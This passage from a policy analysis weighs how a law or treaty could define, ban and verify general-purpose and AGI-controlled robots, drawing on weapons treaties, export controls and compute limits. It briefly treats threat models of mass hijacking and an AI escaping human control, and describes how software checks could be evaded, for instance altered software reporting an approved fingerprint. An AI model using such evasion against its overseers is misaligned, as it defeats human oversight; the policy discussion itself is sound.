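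The tests give different results for the humanoid because they cover what different people can get from it. Its purpose, domain and breadth describe what a law-abiding owner gets, which is a machine that moves boxes. Its latent capability describes what a hijacker gets, or what every owner gets after an update. Legislators can reasonably allow this humanoid if they mainly worry about misunderstood instructions, but not if they worry about mass hijacking or an AGI that takes over existing robots.

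By contrast, a test based on a robot's looks or label would probably miss the simple arm, although its controller is the most general in the table. The arm's body keeps its breadth just under the limit, so giving it a longer reach, or adding a few tasks that suit a small arm to the list, could make it illegal. A breadth near the limit seems roughly right for a machine that can do many different tasks but only small ones.

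The law's breadth test should exclude tasks that a person steers the robot through, because otherwise it would mostly measure the operator's skill. Most surgical robots, for example, move only when a surgeon moves the controls. With a person steering, one of them might peel a grape, tie a knot and thread a needle, and a two-armed humanoid under remote control might pass half the tasks on the list. The latent test covers what the same body could do without that person.

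No single test is good enough, but a combination could work. Breadth is the best measure of how general-purpose a robot is, and measuring it again with the best available controller covers the locked humanoid. Stated purpose and approved domain would then be useful mainly as evidence and for deciding which robots to test first.

### Drexler and fleets of narrow machines

Suppose that ten machines can each do 18 of the 200 tasks and that no two machines share a task. Each has a breadth of 9% and passes comfortably. If one program sends work to all ten, together they can do

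10 × 18 ÷ 200 = 90%

of the list. A homeowner who asks for dinner and a clean kitchen may not care whether one robot does the work or ten.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the software version of this, which he called comprehensive AI services. Many AI systems each provide a bounded service, such as translating or designing a part. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can keep extending what it does. It would eventually have very general abilities, even though no single system in it was a general agent with its own goals. Drexler writes mainly about AI systems, not robot bodies, but the idea extends easily to a program that directs a fleet of robots.

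Supporters of a ban can cite Drexler's view that AGI agents offer no compelling value beyond what narrow services could provide, and argue that society would therefore give up little by banning them. Opponents can reply that if narrow services add up to general ability, a ban on general machines would not keep that ability out of the world. Drexler also warns that the services could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

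In robotics, supporters of general-purpose machines have the stronger argument for now. A software service can develop another service without building anything, but a fleet of task-specific robots may need a new machine for a new physical task, and somebody has to design, manufacture and deliver it. A general-purpose robot can at least attempt the task immediately. This advantage shrinks if automated factories become fast and cheap.

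A drafter could count all the machines under one controller as a single robot. That would close the gap, but it could also ban the many specialised machines used by a large farm or hospital, which most supporters of a ban want to keep. A cap on how many machines one controller may direct would better prevent mass hijacking, without requiring anyone to measure generality. The cap would do little about job losses, since ten narrow machines can replace a cleaner and a cook as thoroughly as one general robot can.

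### Brooks on banning conduct

Brooks made a more basic objection in a short 2017 blog post about calls to control AI. He argued that AI was one of several interchangeable ways to reach the same result. Engineers built precise cruise missiles without anything people would now call AI, and could build swarms of killer drones without it too. People who dislike what such weapons do, he wrote, should "work to ban the things they do". He also challenged those who wanted new rules to name one person who would have to act differently, and to explain how that would make the world safer.

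His point about interchangeable technologies is good advice for anyone drafting a ban, and it doesn't depend on his view in the same post that AI was "not particularly powerful", which is now badly out of date. If a law banned robots with vision-language-action models, companies would switch to another kind of controller and sell robots with the same abilities. Defining the banned robots by the tasks they can do avoids this problem.

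A ban on general-purpose robots can also meet his challenge, because it would change behaviour in specific ways. Companies that now plan to sell household humanoids would have to sell something else, and a hijacker would have fewer capable robots to take over. People can still doubt that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

Banning only harmful conduct would be much simpler, because nobody would need to count a robot's tasks. The law already prohibits assault, burglary and spying, whoever or whatever carries them out, and it could also prohibit civilian robots from carrying weapons or restraining people. Such rules work well against people whom the police can find and punish, but badly against a foreign government. They work even worse against an AI system that has escaped human control, because the first clear violation might come too late for anyone to respond. When a single act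 could be disastrous, societies often regulate the equipment as well as the act. For example, governments restrict explosives even though murder is already illegal.

Whether Brooks is right therefore depends on the harm. Rules about conduct are better than a definition of generality for dealing with stalking, physical assault and armed robots. The reasons to define the machine are the risks that many robots could be hijacked at once and that AI could stop needing people.

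### Treaty definitions as precedents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. It counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be turned into mustard gas, so a few drums of it would be normal at an ink factory but suspicious at an army barracks. Because the definition doesn't depend on a list, it also covers poisons not yet invented.

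The convention's reliance on purpose would not transfer well to robots, because people who want a ban object even to a humanoid sold for housework, which is a peaceful purpose. The check on types and quantities is more useful. A regulator could require that a robot's body and computer fit the tasks its maker declares. A maker that declared box moving but fitted five-fingered hands would have to justify them. Least functionality would then serve as evidence about purpose, and using a false label would be much riskier.

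Governments have taken the opposite approach with autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that people define these weapons by what they do, not by how they look. A remotely operated drone may leave every decision to a person, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

The most common definition comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* quotes it as covering a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". In 2025, one of the most contested points at the talks in Geneva was whether to add "identify" to "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. This would narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to do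 all three things to count. The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included the word and specified that a weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets.

The group of government experts agreed on a wording in September 2026. It covers weapons and other components "operating together" if the combination "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with deadly results and without an operator stepping in. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. Applied to robots, this approach would define the banned kind by what a robot is capable of doing, even if it is sold for a narrower purpose.

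There is still disagreement about what the agreed wording covers. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari objects to the removal of the phrase "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to components the weapon needed in order to work. A weather station that sent data to a missile battery was excluded if the battery could fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor might count just because it can send information to a weapon. If different machines in a network take turns finding and checking targets, it may be impossible to say in advance which of them form the weapon. The chair said the new wording meant much the same as the old, but Sari's reading seems closer to the text. A law on robots would face the same difficulty with Drexler's services, since a kitchen arm, a ceiling camera and a rented model could be one robot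 when working together and three separate products a few hours later.

A definition that is broad in one respect can still leave out things people worry about. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI that only advises soldiers on whom to target. A ban on general-purpose robots would similarly not cover an AGI that tells people what to do through an earpiece.

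Disputes about a definition are often also about how strict the rules will be. Before the final session of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked governments not to weaken or narrow the draft definition. The definition survived in some form, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had other parts of the draft weakened. The draft lost its references to predictability, reliability, and the design and development of the weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Autonomous weapons have a much narrower set of functions than household robots, so agreeing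 on an international definition of generality could easily take longer.

### A model clause

A national law could start from something like this:

1. Nobody may sell or operate on Earth a general-purpose robot or an AGI-based robot, wherever its controller runs.
2. A machine is a general-purpose robot if it can do more than 20% of the reference tasks at least 60% of the time, without new hardware and without a person steering it. It may use its present controller or any other that a skilled person could install or connect within 40 hours.
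3. A machine is an AGI-based robot if its controller is on the regulator's list of AGI systems. The regulator must list every system that reaches a set score on a test named in this law.
4. The regulator publishes the families of reference tasks, keeps the individual tasks secret and replaces them every year.

The numbers are placeholders. The reliability is low because the clause is mainly about hijacking and loss of control. Paragraph 3 leaves the definition of AGI open and requires legislators to choose a test and defend their choice. They could drop paragraph 2 or 3 to ban only one of the two classes. The humanoid that moves boxes would be illegal with dexterous hands but probably legal with flat pads.

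The clause needs several exemptions. Licensed laboratories and factories would need permission to build and test robots, including those meant for space. Emergency services could keep a limited number for disasters. Disabled people who need physical help at home could get a licensed robot, although this exemption might grow very large as populations age. Surgical robots that move only under a surgeon's control could stay in use. Armies would certainly ask for an exemption too, but a broad one would exclude from the ban the robots that matter most in a coup.

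The weakest point is the phrase "any other" in paragraph 2, which makes a robot's legal status depend on the best controller in the world at the time. Suppose a company sells 50,000 robots that score 15% with every controller available in 2027. Two years later, another company releases a controller that raises their score to 45%. All 50,000 are now illegal, although neither their owners nor their maker has changed them. Legislators could prevent this by judging each robot only against the controllers that existed when it went on sale. That would be fairer to owners, but it would leave 50,000 general-purpose bodies in use and available to any person or AGI that obtained the new controller.

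## How a ban could be enforced and verified

A ban like the one in the model clause would have to cover a fast-growing number of machines. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official at its industry ministry expected over 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times (2026). Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026) cites an industry estimate of about 17,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, 84.7% of them from China. The two counts may use different definitions of a humanoid, but production has clearly grown several times over in a year.

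The two figures give an idea of how many capable robot bodies an authority would have to track, but neither is a count of general-purpose robots. Some of the humanoids they include probably do little more than replay fixed routines, and both figures leave out wheeled machines like the ones that run π0.5.

### Points of control from parts to scrap

An authority could license the strongest joints and most dexterous hands before anyone assembles them into a robot. The factories, shipments and invoices for these parts are fairly easy to inspect. But the robot model π0.7 learned to fold laundry mainly on light, cheap arms, and it peeled cucumbers with two-fingered grippers. Licensing parts would make general-purpose robots weaker and clumsier without eliminating them, and it would inconvenience people who make wheelchairs and factory arms from similar motors.

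Limits on onboard chips would matter only for robots that don't use a remote model.

It is already too late to keep some general controllers out of circulation. Physical Intelligence has published the weights of π0.5 for anyone to download. A model with 5 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

5 × 10⁹ × 2 = 10¹⁰ bytes,

or 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An authority could still license the training of better controllers, particularly where it requires large fleets of robots and human operators to collect data.

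Existing law works best at the point of sale. The American listing of foreign-made robots applies at that point, though Ford (2026) warns in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* that it could strain relations with China. Approval at sale can keep a model out of the shops, but it does not control software that the owner installs afterwards.

The law could require the robot's main chip to reject any software without two digital signatures, one from the maker and one from the regulator. Phones and games consoles already check for their makers' signatures. Owners could get around the lock, as many have on phones, or unplug the robot's computer and run the motors from a laptop. Makers could respond by building joints that take commands only from an approved computer, much as some printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. Even an unbroken lock shows only who approved the software,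 so the regulator would need to find out how many tasks a controller can do before signing it.

Remote control of robots needs a separate rule. The authority could license the companies whose servers direct robots, and require robots to reject connections from anyone else. When a robot changes hands, the new owner could register it, as with a car. Scrapyards could destroy the joints and hands of discarded robots so that nobody can reuse them in unregistered ones.

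| Point of control | What an authority could do | Would it catch a general controller loaded after sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Joints and hands | License the strongest and most dexterous | No, but the controller would have a weaker body |
| Onboard chips | Limit speed and memory | Only if the controller is large and has to run on the robot |
| Training and weights | License training and restrict publication | No, once people have copies |
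| Sale | Approve each model and register each robot | No |
| Software updates | Require signatures from maker and regulator | Yes, unless the owner gets around the lock |
| Remote operation | License servers and block all others | Yes, if the controller is remote and the block holds |
| Use | Inspect robots at random | Sometimes |
| Resale and scrapping | Record owners and destroy key parts | Only if someone checks the software at resale |

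A ban on AGI-based robots alone would have to rely almost entirely on the controls over software, servers and use, because inspectors could not tell from a robot's body whether AGI controls it.

### China's export licences

China is about to try several of these controls, though for a different purpose. On 30 November 2026, its commerce ministry and customs administration announced that from 29 December companies will need a licence to export certain legged robots. The full announcement appears in ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026).

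A walking robot needs a licence if it meets any one of seven conditions. These include weighing at least 80 kilograms with its battery and rated load, working at −30 °C, having a radio or satellite link, reaching 20 kilometres per hour and climbing a 30-centimetre obstacle. Robots with wheels on their legs have higher thresholds for mobility, such as 25 kilometres per hour and 80 centimetres.

A note exempts one-legged and two-legged robots, and therefore most humanoids, from this part of the list unless they could be combined into a listed robot. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* gives the speed and temperature limits without mentioning this exemption, so a reader could easily assume that the rule covers fast humanoids. Lightning, which runs at 25 kilometres per hour on two legs, apparently needs no licence, while a four-legged robot with the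 same speed does.

The rules for software and technology have no such exemption and apply to items specially designed for any legged robot. These include operating systems, simulators, systems for collecting data and training models, and technology for dexterous hands, task decision-making and robot swarms. Lightning's maker could ship the robot abroad freely but might need a licence to export the know-how behind its running. Motion-control technology for basic research is exempt.

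The licensing of joints shows how a numerical limit might work. A joint designed for a listed robot needs a licence if its torque exceeds 200 newton-metres, roughly enough to hold 40 kilograms at the end of a half-metre limb, and also exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. Suppose that a joint produces 210 newton-metres and weighs 2 kilograms. It has

210 ÷ 2 = 105 newton-metres per kilogram,

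so it needs a licence. With 200 grams of extra casing it would have about 95 and wouldn't.

The announcement includes a rule against this kind of evasion. If a product falls just short of the limits, its exporter must write the exact figures on the customs form, and officials can hold the shipment while they question the figures. A law on general-purpose robots could include a similar rule, since a maker whose robots all scored 19% on a test with a 20% limit would attract attention.

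The commerce ministry justifies the licences by pointing to military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and says it will approve applications that meet the rules. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher, Zhou Mi, who thinks the licences could help keep robots out of regional conflicts. Reuters suggests that China may also want to use its near-monopoly on many robot parts as leverage. Both motives may be real. None of the limits depends on how many tasks a robot can do or whether its controller is AGI, and companies in China can still make and use all of these robots.

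### Identity codes and the planned ethics standard

China is also building a register that inspectors could use. In May 2026 a committee under the industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. The platform covers everything from development to recycling, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). Soha reports that the code includes the robot's hardware specifications and an assessed level of intelligence, and that makers and operators can track data such as joint wear and repairs.

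By May the platform had assigned codes to about 28,000 humanoids from more than 100 companies, according to ITHome. On 6 November the ministry published draft rules that would extend identity codes to every type of robot, including industrial arms, and took comments until 5 December.

The ethics standard is at an earlier stage. Xinhua (2026) reports that the ministry asked for comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan to write a mandatory standard for humanoids. The planned standard would require each robot to have a unique code that nobody can alter, and its data to be permanently destroyed when it is scrapped. Robots would also have to keep reminding people that they are robots and could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally. The published summaries do not mention any limit on the range of tasks robots can perform.

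A code identifies a robot's body and stays the same when someone replaces the controller. It would still be very useful for enforcing a ban, because inspectors need a list of robots to take a fair sample. But the standard would also require automatic privacy protection in intimate settings, so an inspector who wanted video as proof of what a robot did at home might find that the robot had followed the standard by not recording any.

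### Sampling 100,000 robots

Suppose that a country has 100,000 registered robots and that 0.1% of them, or 100, violate the ban. Inspectors choose n robots at random. If v is the share in violation and d is the chance that an inspector recognises a violation when looking at one, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − v × d)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 ÷ (v × d), by the same rule of thumb as for failure rates. If inspectors recognise every violation they see, they need

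3 ÷ (0.001 × 1) = 3,000 robots.

If they recognise only one in ten, they need

3 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1) = 30,000 robots,

which is almost a third of the total. And if they recognise only one in a hundred, they could inspect all 100,000 robots and still have a 37% chance of finding nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

At two hours per robot, 3,000 inspections would keep about four people busy for a year, and 30,000 would take about 35 people. A government could afford either. However, two hours is far too short for a proper test of breadth. The test with 200 tasks took 1,000 hours, so running it on 3,000 robots would take three million hours. Inspectors would need a much quicker check, which would misclassify some robots. If it wrongly flagged 1% of legal robots, a sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms alongside three real violations.

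Finding one violation leaves roughly 99 others undetected. It might lead investigators to the rest if a single company supplied all the robots, but not if 100 owners had each changed their own. Unregistered robots would not be in the sample.

### Why software violations are hard to recognise

Illegal control software is harder for inspectors to catch than a physical change such as an extra arm, because the owner can remove it before they arrive. An hour's notice is enough to reinstall the approved controller, and if the illegal one runs remotely, the owner only has to disconnect it. Even a surprise inspection may miss a remote controller, since the robot may be docked and the controller may be in another country.

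An inspector can quickly check a robot by comparing its software with the approved version. A computer can reduce a large file to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. But the inspector usually has to rely on the robot to report its own fingerprint, and altered software can report the approved one. A secure chip that measures the software and signs the result would make faking the fingerprint much harder, but it would not detect a second computer attached to the robot.

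Makers also change their controllers often and for good reasons. A robot that has learned the layout of its owner's house may legitimately have a different fingerprint from every other robot. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar neural network then has to work out what it can do, and nobody can identify its tasks by reading five billion numbers. A network trained to carry boxes can have the same size and structure as one trained to do all housework.

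Network traffic might help to identify banned robots. An internet provider could notice the steady stream of data from a robot that sends camera images to a data centre all day, even if it couldn't read the contents. But a robot steered remotely by a person, which the model clause exempts, would produce much the same traffic because the person needs the same images. An owner watching a pet through the robot's camera could also produce a steady stream.

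Recognising an AGI controller would be harder still. The robot might send its images to a company that offers both AGI and weaker models, and only that company would know which model it had used. Inspectors would do better to examine the company's records than the robot.

### Why a country might cheat

Governments have a reason to cheat as well. If other countries give up general-purpose robots, a country that keeps them can sell cheaper goods and perhaps equip its army better. In the simplest terms, cheating pays when

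gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose a government expects to gain $50 billion from a secret programme. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty above $100 billion should deter it. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $500 billion, and other countries may not be willing to impose one that large. A government that fears military defeat may ignore this calculation. It might also cheat only because it expects its rivals to.

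China would have a particular reason to refuse a ban. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents a national effort to reach AGI partly by giving AI a body. Many Chinese researchers think that language models are limited because they learn from descriptions of the world, and that AI needs to learn by acting in it. The Beijing city government named "embodied intelligence" as one of its new paths in a 2023 plan for general AI. A national guide from October 2024 ranks embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee listed embodied intelligence among the technologies it wanted to develop faster.

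Plans and speeches are good evidence of what officials want to fund, but much weaker evidence that giving AI a body is a route to AGI. In China, "embodied" also covers cars, drones and even agents in simulated worlds, many of which a ban on general-purpose robots would not affect. But the leading American companies are pursuing AGI mainly through language models, so a treaty that banned only general-purpose robots would require China to give up part of its AGI strategy while American companies continued theirs. Chinese negotiators would probably want limits on American data centres in return.

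Military interests complicate inspection further. *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* (Cheung, 2025) reports that universities linked to the Chinese army sit on the national committee that writes standards for humanoids, and that the standards require Chinese cryptography. If the Chinese authorities controlled the key a secure chip used to sign its reports, a foreign inspector would have to trust them not to sign false ones. China would have the same worry about American chips.

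### Chemical, biological and autonomous weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that international inspection can work on a large scale. By 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They also inspect ordinary chemical plants. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in that country, but no member has ever done so.

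Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. The inspections had removed most of Syria's stockpile, but they missed chemicals the government kept or failed to stop it from making more. Violations of a robot ban could be harder to prove, because sarin can leave traces in soil and blood, while a robot that ran an illegal controller last month may carry no trace of it.

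The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then secretly ran a weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. Robot makers could reasonably raise both objections. An inspector who copied a robot's controller to test it, for example, would be holding the company's most valuable product.

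In both biology and robotics, much of the equipment has both legal and illegal uses, and a small team can do a lot. But a large fleet of robots is harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, so inspectors should be more likely to find illegal robot bodies than illegal software.

Talks on autonomous weapons have not yet reached the question of inspection. Last October, 163 states backed a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument, Anews reports. But the November 2026 review conference in Geneva decided by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the convention on conventional weapons could block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding limits. The conference only extended the expert talks by two years, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree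 to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol.

Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with the ban on landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A robot treaty without the United States and China would not bind the two countries that matter most.

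### RAND's two doubts and the replies

Drawing on earlier debates about autonomous weapons, Vermeer and colleagues doubt that people would agree on broad bans or that inspectors could verify them.

Supporters can reply that a narrower ban would be easier to agree on. Vermeer and colleagues themselves suggest prohibiting fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits can't justify the risk. Few companies would lose much from such a ban. Supporters can also start before the industry has many customers to mobilise, and Vermeer and colleagues agree that designs and standards are cheaper to change now than later.

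Trade rules can also make countries want to join an unpopular restriction. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers. It also gave poorer countries money to switch. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because manufacturers soon had substitutes for most of those chemicals, whereas task-specific robots may never be good substitutes for a general-purpose one in a small home. RAND's doubt about reaching agreement seems right for a broad ban but too pessimistic for several narrow ones.

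The doubt about verification concerns malicious builders, who would ignore the ban, as well as loopholes and the sheer number of robots.

Having more robots would hardly increase the number of inspections needed, because the sample size depends mainly on the share of robots in violation. About 3,000 inspections would detect a violation rate of 0.1% as well among ten million robots as among 100,000. Widespread violations would be the easiest to find. If 5% of robots were illegal, 60 inspections would probably reveal it, or 600 if inspectors recognised only one violation in ten. The strongest reasons for a ban, mass hijacking and an AI that no longer needs people, both involve large numbers of robots, so inspections could serve their main purpose even if they missed a few hobbyists.

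The reply works much better for robot bodies than for their controllers. Nobody can build 50,000 dexterous humanoids overnight, so last month's inspection is still a decent guide to how many exist. But a single software update could make last month's check of their controllers worthless. RAND's doubt about verification is therefore strongest for the part of the ban that would sacrifice the least, which is prohibiting AGI controllers on robots that remain legal.

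### Controlling robots or computing power

Someone who mainly fears AGI could try to control the computers instead. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a neural network is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the small pieces of text, image or movement that the network learns from. For a robot controller with 5 billion parameters and, say, 5 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

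A hundred data-centre chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% efficiency, could perform about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP in six weeks. Training a model at the 10²⁷ FLOP limit that Aguirre proposes would take 100,000 such chips more than nine months. Those chips would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite.

The supply chain for advanced chips is also much narrower than the one for robots. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Soha counts more than 140 Chinese companies making humanoids alone. A treaty on computing power would involve fewer factories and sites, and far fewer private homes, than a robot ban.

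Limits on the computing power used for training could be evaded. Smugglers have got restricted chips into China, and a government could spread a training run across several sites. Aguirre accepts that the limits might also have to fall as algorithms improve. Limits on training also wouldn't prevent the use of models that already exist. If Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, anyone who steals a copy needs only enough chips to run it.

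Running a controller in many robots also takes a lot of computing power. π0.7 uses five data-centre chips when its image model is running, so a million robots operating at once would need up to five million chips if they didn't share any. More efficient models and cheaper onboard chips will probably reduce that figure a great deal. Until then, the owners of large data centres could cut off many general-purpose robots at once, and inspectors could learn more about remote controllers in those data centres than in people's homes.

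Limits on computing power look like the better starting point for a ban on AGI-based robots, because they could stop anyone from training a new AGI, whether or not it was meant for a robot. They would do almost nothing to stop a company from training a controller like π0.7. To keep out general-purpose robots that don't use AGI, a country would have to restrict joints, hands, sales and software updates, and some owners would still get around the software locks.
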